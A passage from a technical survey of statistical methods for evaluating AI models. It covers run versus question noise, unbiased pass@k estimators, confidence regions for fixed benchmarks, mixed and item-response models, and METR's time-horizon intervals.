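Run noise is the larger part once ρ exceeds 0.66. Run noise also makes the correlation between observed scores lower than ρ. In this case, with one run per question, a ρ of 0.66 would give an observed correlation of about 0.49. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports observed correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular evaluations. Some pairs of models would therefore show the pattern that Wang describes even with the small run variance that Zhou and colleagues measured, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

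Temperature explains another part of the difference. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that question noise was larger than run noise in the paired differences at a temperature of 0.2. The order reversed at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same. The LeetCode runs used a temperature close to 0.2. Across evaluations, Wang found that run noise tends to be larger at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.

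Combining pairing with repetition can make a comparison much more precise. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions. For two models that each pass about half of them, Wang calculates that the smallest difference an unpaired comparison with one run each can establish is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repetition helps much more after pairing because pairing removes most of the question noise, which repetition can't reduce.

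Averaging over runs helps most with closely related models. Wang examined two versions of a model, trained differently from the same checkpoint, on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from sampling questions was about a sixth of the standard error from sampling runs. Averaging over 36 runs would make the two equal and reduce the total standard error to about 0.24 of its single-run value. Achieving the same reduction by adding questions would take about 17 times as many questions.

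Paired comparisons can still be inconclusive. The 12 unresolved pairs on LeetCode come from paired comparisons with five runs each. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 59.6% and 59.0%, and a difference of 0.6 points is too small to establish with 99 problems.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for evaluators who have only published scores and one run per question. The standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. An unpaired calculation would make it √2 times as large. The rule is exact if both models have the same success probability on each question and these probabilities follow a particular U-shaped distribution, for which μ_w and σ_b² both equal p(1 − p)/2. Pairing then cancels all the question variance and leaves the run variance of the two models, 2μ_w = p(1 − p). The rule fails on multiple-choice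 tests when the models do little better than guess, and Wang checked it only on tests of correctness.

With enough runs, an evaluator can detect a difference of any size if it is consistent across questions. In another of Wang's examples, model A passes each of 100 true-or-false questions with probability 0.60 and model B with probability 0.61. The difference is the same on every question, so the question noise is zero. With one run each, the standard error of the difference is 7 points and the models are indistinguishable. After each model has run every question about 190 times, the standard error is half a point, and the one-point difference is barely detectable. But if users ask each question many times and take the most common answer, both models will get nearly every question right, so the difference in average score won't matter to them.

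## Pass@k, thresholds and other nonlinear scores

An average score has no Monte Carlo bias, because a question's observed pass rate p̂ equals its success probability p on average. Many evaluations report something else, such as the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Scores of this kind are curved functions of p, and putting p̂ into a curved function f gives an answer that is wrong on average. With R runs,

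bias ≈ f″(p) × p(1 − p)/(2R)

where f″ is the second derivative of f. An estimated log likelihood is biased for the same reason, with the logarithm as f and simulation draws in place of runs. Adding questions does not help if f curves the same way everywhere, since the errors then all have the same sign.

### Pass@k and its plug-in bias

Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

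pass@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The measure makes most sense when unit tests or another check can identify the attempt that worked.

The obvious estimate of pass@k, 1 − (1 − p̂)ᵏ, is too low on average. For a question with p = 0.1 and k = 5, the true value is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.410. The table shows what an evaluator would report after ten runs, using this estimate and an unbiased one.

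| Passes in ten runs | Probability | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 or more | 0.013 | about 0.93 | about 0.98 |
| Average | | 0.349 | 0.410 |

With 1,000 questions of this kind, the plug-in score would be close to 0.349 with a standard error of 0.009, so a 95% interval would almost never contain 0.410. Chen and colleagues note that the gap does not fully close even when the number of runs exceeds 5k. In this example, 25 runs give an average score of 0.384. The bias also makes comparisons unfair, because a model looks better simply for having had more runs.

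Applying the formula to the overall score causes a larger error in the opposite direction. If half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the average score is 0.5 and the formula gives 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969. The true pass@5 is 0.705, because extra attempts add little on the easy questions and all five attempts often fail on the hard ones.

### The unbiased estimator and its limit

The unbiased estimate for a question with c passes in R runs is

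1 − C(R − c, k)/C(R, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It is the share of all possible sets of k recorded runs that contain at least one pass. With one pass in ten runs, half of the sets of five include that pass, so the estimate is 0.5. Any k different runs are k independent attempts, so every set is a fair trial of pass@k, and the estimator averages over all of them. The plug-in formula corresponds to drawing k runs with replacement, which can pick the same failure twice. (The test cases of a single program don't count as attempts, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, because they all check the same attempt.)

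The estimator needs k ≤ R because it relies on choosing k different runs from the R available. No other unbiased estimator based on c avoids this limit, because the expected value of anything calculated from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most R, and (1 − p)ᵏ has degree k. The logarithm is not a polynomial, so a fixed number of pass-or-fail draws can never give an unbiased estimate of a log probability.

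At k = R the estimate is 1 if any run passed and 0 otherwise, which makes it very noisy. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@8 from eight attempts on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, so its score is the share of issues solved at least once. This score is unbiased, but run noise alone can give it a standard error of up to 2.2 points. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends at least 2k to 4k runs for a stable estimate. An unbiased estimate of the run variance also requires R ≥ 2k, because that variance contains the term (1 − p)²ᵏ. For k = 1 this is the familiar requirement of two runs per question.

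The standard error for generalized accuracy works as it does for an average score, with the unbiased estimates in place of the question averages.

### Comparing pass@k curves

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers usually raises a model's pass@1, but the original model sometimes overtakes the trained one at large k. Several papers treat such a crossover as evidence that training only sharpens what the model could already do. Yang (2026) argues in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossover, because estimates at neighboring k use the same runs and are almost perfectly correlated, and because a crossover is a claim about two parts of the curve at once. Yang computes a band that covers the whole curve of differences (trained minus original) with 95% probability, and requires the band to lie above zero at some k and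 below zero at a larger k.

Of nine public models tested at their usual output limits, only one met this criterion, narrowly, and none did after a correction for multiple comparisons. A cleaner test used 1,060 competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens, which cut off far fewer answers. Two small models did show a crossover in that test. One of them, DeepScaleR, was 7.6 points ahead of its original model at k = 1 and 2.0 points behind at k = 128.

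The curvature of pass@k helps explain how this can happen. The original model solved two of the problems in 14 of 128 runs each. After training, another of Yang's models solved one of them in 105 of 128 runs and the other in none. The average pass rate on the two problems rose from 11% to 41%, while pass@128 fell from 100% to 50%.

As with average scores, adding questions usually helps more than adding runs when the target is a wider population. In Yang's simulations for one pair of models, about a million runs detected the trained model's loss 88% of the time when spread over 4,000 questions, but only 49% of the time when spread over 1,000.

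A large k also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly accepts each failed attempt with independent probability 2%, it will accept at least one of 128 failed attempts with probability 92%. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, studied a damaged model that wrote invalid Python on two thirds of its attempts. Its pass@128 on 421 programming problems was 96.4% according to an AI judge and 28.3% according to tests that ran the code. The test figure is probably too low, because some prompts omitted a function name that the tests expected. But removing only the judge's approvals of code that Python could not parse lowered the judge's figure to 66.5%.

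### Reliability and threshold scores

Some users need every attempt to succeed. The chance that all k attempts pass is pᵏ, which curves upward, so here the plug-in estimate is too high on average. With p = 0.9, ten runs and k = 5, the true value is 0.590 and the plug-in estimate averages 0.651. The unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(R, k), the share of sets of k runs in which every run passed. It also requires k ≤ R.

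An evaluator can also report the share of questions that the model solves at least half the time (p ≥ 0.5). Each question's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5, so it is not a polynomial in p and has no unbiased estimator for any number of runs. With five runs, a question with p = 0.4 has a 32% chance of passing at least three, in which case the evaluator wrongly includes it. With 128 runs, the chance of wrongly including it is only about 1%.

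The errors cancel only if the questions just above the threshold balance those just below it. Suppose the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each question is run four times. Every number of passes from zero to four is then equally likely, so 60% of questions pass at least half their runs, although only 50% have a success probability of at least one half.

### Confidence regions for a fixed suite

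In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) constructs intervals for all these scores. The questions and their success probabilities pᵢ are fixed, and the number of passes on each question in R runs is binomial. The target is the average of h(pᵢ) over the suite, where h can be any bounded function, so it is the counterpart of benchmark accuracy.

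The method searches over every possible distribution G of success probabilities and keeps those that fit the data:

1. For about 30 values of j, fixed in advance, compute Tⱼ, the share of questions with at least j passes.
2. Calculate the share that G predicts. A question with success probability p has at least j passes with some probability Pⱼ(p), and the predicted share μⱼ is the average of Pⱼ over G.
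3. Calculate the variance that G implies for Tⱼ. This is Vⱼ/N, where Vⱼ is the average of Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) over G.
4. Keep G if, for every j, Tⱼ and μⱼ differ by at most √(2LVⱼ/N) + L/(3N). Here L = log(2M/0.05) for a 95% interval, and M is the number of values of j.
5. Report the smallest and largest average of h among the distributions that remain.

The margin in step 4 comes from Bernstein's inequality, which holds for samples of any size, so coverage is at least 95% for any number of questions, any number of runs and any set of success probabilities. This guarantee holds for all bounded scores simultaneously, so an evaluator can choose the score after seeing the results. Both μⱼ and Vⱼ are averages over G, so replacing the square root with straight lines turns the search into a linear program.

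Older methods of this type use the variance μⱼ(1 − μⱼ), which would be right if every repetition of the evaluation drew new questions. By the law of total variance, it exceeds Vⱼ by the variance of Pⱼ across questions. If the model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, Tⱼ is always exactly 1/2, so its variance is zero, but the older formula gives 1/4. Real suites are often close to this extreme. Ye fitted a distribution to Monkey Business, a public data set with 10,000 runs per problem, and found a median ratio of Vⱼ to μⱼ(1 − μⱼ) of 0.058 at 128 runs. At that ratio, using Vⱼ makes the main term of the margin about a quarter of its size under the older formula.

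The usual alternative puts the observed pass rates into h and resamples the questions to get an interval. In simulations of a smoothed version of "can the model ever solve this?", this plug-in bootstrap had coverage clearly below 95% in 41 of 135 combinations of settings. When Ye resampled real runs from Monkey Business, the bootstrap's worst-case coverage was 0% with 32 runs, 2% with 128 and 70% with 512. Resampling questions shows how much the score varies, but it does not reduce the plug-in bias.

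The guarantee makes Ye's intervals wider. The strongest competitor is AMARI, a method by Ignatiadis and Wager that gives an interval for one score at a time and relies on a large-sample approximation. The table shows the median ratio of the width of Ye's interval to the competitor's. A ratio above 1 means that Ye's is wider.

| Setting and competitor | 32 runs | 128 runs | 512 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
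| Simulation, simpler two-stage method | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Simulation, AMARI | 1.31 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Simulation, AMARI adjusted for three scores | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Monkey Business, AMARI | 1.41 | 1.29 | not run |
| Monkey Business, AMARI adjusted for three scores | 1.24 | 1.12 | not run |
| Wider population of questions, AMARI | 1.98 | 2.14 | 2.33 |

AMARI had no clear shortfall in coverage in these tests, so it is often the better choice for a single score chosen in advance. It is also the natural choice for a wider population. For the share of questions with p ≥ 0.5, other methods also gave slightly narrower intervals than Ye's at 512 runs. Ye's method is more cautious than necessary. In large simulations, the true distribution failed the test in step 4 at most 0.2% of the time, although 5% was allowed.

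Ye also applied the method to Yang's 1,060 competition problems, with 128 runs of DeepScaleR and of the model it was trained from.

| Score | Original model | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|
| Share with p ≥ 0.5 | 56.9% to 65.3% | 67.0% to 72.4% |
| Pass@1024 | 88.5% to 100% | 86.5% to 99.6% |
| Share with p > 0 | 89.1% to 100% | 87.1% to 100% |

The share of these problems solved at least half the time is between 1.5 and 15.6 percentage points higher for DeepScaleR. AMARI's interval for this difference includes zero. For the share of problems a model can ever solve, the lower limit is the share it solved at least once. The upper limit is 100% because the model might still have a tiny chance of solving any problem it failed 128 times.

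### Scores that the runs cannot determine

The intervals for pass@1024 are wide because success probabilities between roughly 1/k and 1/R barely affect the data but strongly affect pass@k, not because the method is flawed. For example, if a question has p = 0.002, the model fails all 64 runs with probability 88%, so the question usually looks the same as one the model can never solve. But in 1,000 attempts, the model would solve it at least once with probability 86%.

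Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, with R runs per question, even unlimited questions do not generally determine pass@k for k > R. If p is a question's chance of passing on a single run, the distribution of passes in R runs determines only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᴿ, while pass@k for k > R also depends on higher powers. With one run per question, for example, a score of 50% fits both a suite where every p is 0.5 and one where half are 0.9 and half are 0.1. Pass@2 is 0.75 in the first suite and 0.59 in the second. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when perfect knowledge of the data's distribution would still leave a range of possible values.

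The width of that range depends on the suite. Singh and Singh used the Monkey Business runs to calculate the range for pass@1000 that would remain with unlimited questions of the same kind.

| Problems and Llama 3 model | Pass@1000 from 10,000 runs | Range with 16 runs | Range with 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, 70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to 100% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
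| GSM8K, 70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

With 64 runs the ranges are surprisingly narrow. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one problem, solved in 13 of 10,000 runs, accounts for all the failures at k = 1000, and every other problem has a pass rate above 20%. But the calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the distribution of passes exactly, while a real suite has perhaps 128 problems from which to estimate it.

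A simple bound allows for the limited number of questions. Let a and b be the ends of a 95% interval for the share of questions that fail all R runs. The failure rate at k > R attempts then lies between a^(k/R) and b. The upper limit holds because extra attempts can't reduce the number of questions solved, and the lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. For the MATH problems with the 8B model and 16 runs, the bound typically puts pass@1000 between 58% and practically 100%. Only the lower limit on pass@1000 is informative, and it is far below the 93.3% obtained from 10,000 runs. The bound uses only the questions with no passes, so a method that uses all the counts can do better.

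### Extrapolating with an assumed distribution

Forecasts of pass@k at large k are usually much more precise than this. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach, which fits a beta distribution to the questions' pass rates and averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over it. A beta distribution has a flexible shape but only two main parameters, so a few hundred questions are enough to estimate them well. The fitted curve then gives a value for every k. The narrow interval accounts for uncertainty about the parameters but not for the possibility that the success probabilities follow some other distribution.

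Singh and Singh tested a closely related model, the beta-binomial, which fits the numbers of passes directly. They fitted it to the distribution of passes in 64 runs and compared its forecast with all 10,000 runs. For this comparison they added half a success and half a failure to each problem's count, so that no problem had a success probability of exactly zero.

| Problems and Llama 3 model | Failure rate at k = 1000 | Beta-binomial forecast |
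|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |

The forecasts are within about four points, which is good enough for many purposes. On GSM8K, though, the forecast failure rate is about 200 times too low, because the fitted curve doesn't account for one very hard problem among 126 fairly easy ones. That error would matter if a "pass" were a successful attack on a safeguard, because the failure rate would then measure how often the safeguard still holds after many attacks.

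An evaluator can check such a forecast by fitting the distribution to some of the runs and predicting pass@k for the full number of runs. A good prediction at k = 128 supports the assumed distribution only down to success probabilities of about 1/128, while a forecast for k = 10,000 depends on much smaller probabilities.

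## Profile intervals for models of ability and question difficulty

The beta-binomial forecasts of pass@k assume a distribution for the success probabilities, whereas mixed models and item response theory assume one for question difficulty. Difficulty is a latent variable, so the likelihood contains an integral for every question, and the profile method applies almost unchanged.

### One integral per question

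Suppose one AI model attempts N questions R times each. The logit of a success probability p is its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A simple mixed model splits it in two:

logit pᵢ = θ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance τ²

Here θ is the AI model's ability, bᵢ is how much easier question i is than the average question, and τ measures how much the questions differ. If the evaluator knew bᵢ, the number of passes cᵢ would simply be binomial. The likelihood therefore averages the binomial probability over all values of bᵢ, and independent questions make it a product:

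L(θ, τ) = ∏ᵢ ∫ C(R, cᵢ) p(b)^cᵢ (1 − p(b))^(R − cᵢ) f(b) db

where p(b) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ − b)) and f is the normal density with variance τ². To profile θ, the evaluator finds the best τ for each value of θ and keeps the values whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

For example, with 170 questions, four runs each, θ = 1 and τ = 2, the curvature of the profile gives θ a standard error of 0.20. If τ were known, it would be 0.19, so estimating τ increases the standard error by about 5%.

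A single run per question is not enough to estimate θ in this way, because the data then determine only the average score. An average score of 64.8% fits θ = 1 with τ = 2 exactly as well as θ = 0.61 with τ = 0. The profile is flat from θ = 0.61 upward, so the interval has no upper limit. Running several AI models on the same questions avoids this problem, because the extent to which they fail the same questions gives information about τ.

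The runs correspond to simulation draws in an average score, but in the mixed model they are data. The binomial term already accounts for their randomness, so SE_stat includes the run noise. SE_mc covers only error from the evaluator's own computation, and it is zero if the integrals are exact.

### From ability to generalized accuracy

An ability of 1 means a 73% chance of passing a question of average difficulty. Generalized accuracy is the average over all questions:

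μ = ∫ p(b) f(b) db

In the example this is 64.8%. It is lower than 73% because the logit curve flattens towards the top. A question two units easier than average has a success probability of 95%, while one two units harder has a success probability of only 27%.

When θ rises, μ rises at a rate equal to the average of p(1 − p), which is the run variance μ_w. In the example μ_w is 0.14, so 0.39 on the ability scale corresponds to about 5.5 points of accuracy if τ stays at 2. But μ also depends on τ, so converting the two ends of the interval for θ does not give a proper interval for μ. The evaluator should profile μ itself. Each pair of μ and τ determines exactly one θ, so for each μ the evaluator only has to search over τ for the best log likelihood. This gives an interval of about ±5.3 points.

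### When the integrals need simulation

One-dimensional integrals are easy to compute by quadrature, which replaces the integral with a weighted sum over chosen points. In the example, 19 evenly spaced values of b are enough to get the generalized accuracy right to four decimal places. An average over random draws would need about 88,000 draws for a typical error of 0.001. Quadrature produces no random scatter for MCAP to measure, so the ordinary cutoff of 1.92 applies.

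Adding more AI models does not change this as long as each has its own fixed ability. If 22 AI models answer the same questions, each question still has one latent difficulty and one integral. Computing the profile for one AI model's ability requires refitting the other 21 abilities and τ.

The integrals become hard to compute when the abilities are random too, for instance because the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about future AI models. Questions and AI models are then crossed random effects. Every ability affects every question, so the likelihood no longer splits into separate factors. Integrating out the difficulties one by one still leaves a 22-dimensional integral over the abilities. With seven points per dimension, this integral would take 7²² evaluations, or about 4 × 10¹⁸. Statistical models with many latent skills have the same problem.

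*Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Asymptotic Theory for Latent Variable Models* (Cui and Xu, 2026) lists several alternatives to simulation, including the Laplace approximation, which replaces the integrand with a bell-shaped curve. The approximation's error is the same on every repetition, so the profile looks smooth and MCAP's estimate of Monte Carlo error would be zero, even if the approximation had distorted the profile.

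They also prove that maximum likelihood converges to the right parameters even when the latent variable is not normal, if both the number of latent draws and the number of observed variables per draw grow. In an evaluation, this means having many questions and testing many AI models on each. With one AI model and four runs, the estimates depend much more on the assumption of normality. Generalized accuracy also depends on the distribution directly, because μ is an average over it.

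### A worked adjustment

Suppose the integrals do need simulation, and that the fitted parabola gives SE_stat = 0.20 and SE_mc = 0.10 on the logit scale. The MCAP cutoff is

δ = 1.92 × (1 + 0.10²/0.20²) = 2.40

and the interval extends 1.96 × √(0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.44 to each side instead of 0.39. With τ fixed at 2, that is 6.2 points of generalized accuracy instead of 5.5. Unlimited computing would narrow the interval by 11%. Beyond that, only more questions or more runs would help, and even unlimited runs on the 170 questions would leave a standard error of 2/√170 = 0.15.

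Simulating the one-dimensional example badly would produce about these figures. With 16 fresh random draws per question, each log likelihood has a noise of about 3.4 log units, and 21 points between θ = 0.5 and θ = 1.5 then give an SE_mc of 0.10. (Nineteen quadrature points would have cost about the same and left practically no noise.)

Points this close together give imprecise estimates of the curvature and therefore of SE_stat, as in the earlier MCAP example. Spreading them from 0 to 2 would halve SE_mc and lower the cutoff to 2.04.

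### What mixed models narrowed in NIST's evaluation

Keller and colleagues fitted generalized linear mixed models, which include the model above, to results from 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the simple average gave valid but wide intervals. Running each question several times narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further while giving similar accuracy estimates. NIST attributes the mixed model's added precision to its additional assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

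How much precision these assumptions add depends on the suite. In the example with 170 questions and one AI model, they add almost none: the standard error of generalized accuracy is 2.68 points from the mixed model and 2.69 from the simple average. The gain is larger if the AI model is almost certain to pass or fail nearly every question and the other AI models' results show how hard each question is. In the extreme case of an AI model that scores 50% and never varies between runs, the mixed model would narrow the interval by a fifth. This gain requires that the difficulties be normally distributed and that a question that is hard for one AI model be just as hard for the rest.

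The fitted difficulties show that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 AI models. The estimates bore little relation to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis combines a prior distribution for the parameters with the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for this kind of analysis. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws θ, τ and all the bᵢ together from their posterior. Ignoring the bᵢ in each draw has the same effect as integrating over them, so the analyst never has to compute the integrals. The posterior for θ averages over τ,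 whereas a profile uses the τ that maximizes the likelihood at each θ.

This method also has simulation error, because the ends of a 95% interval are percentiles of the draws. With 400 effectively independent draws, each end is uncertain by about 0.13 posterior standard deviations, and with 10,000 by about 0.03. With enough draws, the analyst doesn't need to adjust the interval. A chain that has not reached the posterior is a worse problem, because its results can look precise and be wrong. Luettgau and colleagues consider quality control the difficult part of the method, since the analyst has to check convergence before interpreting anything.

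They recommend the approach especially for small data sets, with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The reason is partial pooling, in which each group's estimate borrows from the others. Suppose that an AI model's ability varies between subject areas with a standard deviation of 0.5 around an average of 1, and that ten questions in one area give an estimate of −1 with a standard error of 0.8. The pooled estimate is

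1 + (−1 − 1) × 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.44

with a standard error of 0.42. The interval is about half as wide, but nearly three quarters of the apparent weakness has gone. If the areas really are alike, this is the better estimate. If the evaluator chose that area because it might be an exception, the pooling assumes away the thing to be measured.

A 95% Bayesian interval contains the parameter with 95% probability, given the prior and the model. This doesn't guarantee 95% coverage over repeated evaluations, which has to be checked separately. With ten questions, the prior can affect the interval considerably.

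### What item response theory requires of AI models

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the abilities of students and the properties of questions from the same answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, is the equation above with an ability for each AI model m:

logit p = θₘ + bᵢ

The two-parameter version is logit p = aᵢ(θₘ + bᵢ), where the discrimination aᵢ determines how sharply the question separates strong from weak AI models. A three-parameter version adds gᵢ, the chance of guessing the answer:

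p = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)/(1 + exp(−aᵢ(θₘ + bᵢ)))

All three assume that an AI model with a higher θ is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so the AI models rank in the same order on every question. They also assume that a question has the same parameters for every AI model, and that answers are independent once ability and question parameters are known.

In the Rasch model, if all AI models answer the same questions equally often, the estimate of an AI model's ability θ depends only on its total number of passes, not on which questions it passed.

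Estimating the question parameters also takes many respondents. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries to one AI model may reduce noise but do not create new respondents. A school test can draw on thousands of students, but an AI evaluation often has only a few dozen AI models, some of them closely related. The paper's standard errors for question parameters treat all of an AI model's answers as one unit, and its standard errors for ability treat each question as one unit. They therefore account for dependence within a unit, but not for dependence between related AI models or related questions.

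They also combine pass-or-fail answers with the probabilities that some AI models report for the correct option. In their simulations, adding AI models with reported probabilities improved the estimates of the question parameters more than adding the same number of models with pass-or-fail answers. Adding pass-or-fail answers to an already precise set of probabilities could increase the error, because the method weighted both equally.

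### Do AI models find the same questions hard?

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined the common order on 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. OpenBuddy and Smaug differ by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy does better on adjective order and Smaug does better on logical deduction.

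To describe such patterns they add a term to the Rasch model:

logit p = θₘ + bᵢ − distance(zₘ, wᵢ)

Each AI model has a position zₘ on a two-dimensional map, and each question has a position wᵢ. If a question is close to an AI model, that model is more likely to answer it correctly than the question's general difficulty implies. The questions of a navigation task formed two clusters on the map, one with the 145 questions whose answer is "No" and the other with the 105 whose answer is "Yes". Some of the apparent difference in skill is therefore associated with whether the correct answer is "Yes" or "No".

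In a separate test of 18 open-weight models, this grouping was stronger when the evaluation scored option labels such as A or B than when it scored the text of the options. Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each AI model's score came from its tendency to do better on particular answers. Removing that part moved two AI models whose totals differed by 14 questions hundreds of places in opposite directions. The shift depends on the fitted model, and a small change in score can move an AI model many places when 1,348 are ranked close together, but a single θ clearly leaves out something that affects rankings.

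Intervals from a Rasch model are also too narrow for comparisons between AI models. Under the model's assumptions, the choice of questions cancels out of the difference between two abilities, and only run noise remains. For two AI models like the one in the example, with 170 questions and four runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.14. If each AI model also has its own strengths and weaknesses from question to question, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, the standard error should be roughly 0.19. Representing these strengths and weaknesses with latent positions for both questions and AI models again produces integrals that do not separate, so simulation and MCAP could be useful.

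### Do question parameters survive translation?

Translating a question tests the assumption that it keeps its parameters. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted all three versions separately to each language of two translated benchmarks: MGSM, with 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, with 400 questions in seven. About 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered each benchmark. The table shows Kendall's W, which is 1 if all languages rank the questions identically and close to 0 if the rankings agree only by chance.

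| Question parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU, by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination (two-parameter model) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

Question difficulty is moderately consistent between languages, but discrimination is hardly consistent at all. The rank correlation of difficulties was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Separate halves of the set of language models gave similar parameters within a language, so the differences between languages are not mainly due to estimation noise.

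The instability is also concentrated in particular questions. On MGSM, the typical spread of a question's difficulty rank across languages was about 3 places for the most stable question and 92 for the least stable. An evaluator can therefore remove the questions that shift instead of dropping a whole language.

The simplest statistical model preserved rankings best when a test was shortened. Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the questions that were most informative under each model, then compared the resulting ranking of held-out language models with their ranking on the full benchmark. The median rank correlation was 0.97 on MGSM and 1.00 on Global MMLU with the one-parameter model, and 0.95 and 0.69 with the three-parameter model. A profile interval for ability leaves out this source of error if it treats question parameters from another language as known.

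### How METR forms intervals for time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, ties difficulty to something measurable, the time a skilled person needs for a task. The 50% time horizon of an AI model is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is one half. In an account of its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve, which in a slightly rearranged form is

P(pass) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

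where t is the task length, h the time horizon and β the steepness. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI model typically attempts every task eight times. METR finds the h and β that maximize a weighted log likelihood, in which each task enters with its success rate and a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks thus counts as much as four tasks on their own.

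Profiling h over β would require no simulation, because the curve has no latent variable. But the cutoff of 1.92 would not be valid, because it assumes a true log likelihood of independent observations, and tasks of equal length are not equally hard. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had uneven results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

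If the mixed tasks have a success probability of one half, two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 2/3. Treating six attempts per task as independent observations would make the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + 5 × 2/3), or about 2.1.

METR uses a bootstrap instead. It resamples the families, then tasks within families, then attempts within tasks, and refits the curve each time. METR (2026) estimates that reproducing the whole analysis takes about 300,000 fits, most of them for the intervals. Like the two-level bootstrap for average scores, this bootstrap counts some noise twice, which tends to make the intervals a little too wide.

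The intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On a log scale, the interval extends twice as far above the estimate as below it. The suite has few very long tasks and none over 30 hours, so the data give little information about where a strong AI model's success rate drops. For the same reason, a profile likelihood would fall slowly above the estimate.

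METR also recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 under other reasonable choices.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve | 12.0 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 hours |
| Same steepness β for all AI models | about 8.4 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Only tasks that are not public | 7.2 hours |

In the second row, better results lower the horizon, which looks paradoxical. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% later. All five figures lie inside the bootstrap interval, partly because the interval is so wide. Resampling tasks cannot detect a curve with the wrong shape. The version with a common β best predicted results on left-out task families.

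METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

### A time horizon with latent difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a mixed model. They model a task's difficulty as a smooth function of its log length, plus random effects for the task and its family. They also allow extra correlation among an AI model's attempts at the same task, since an AI model can be unusually good or bad at a particular task.

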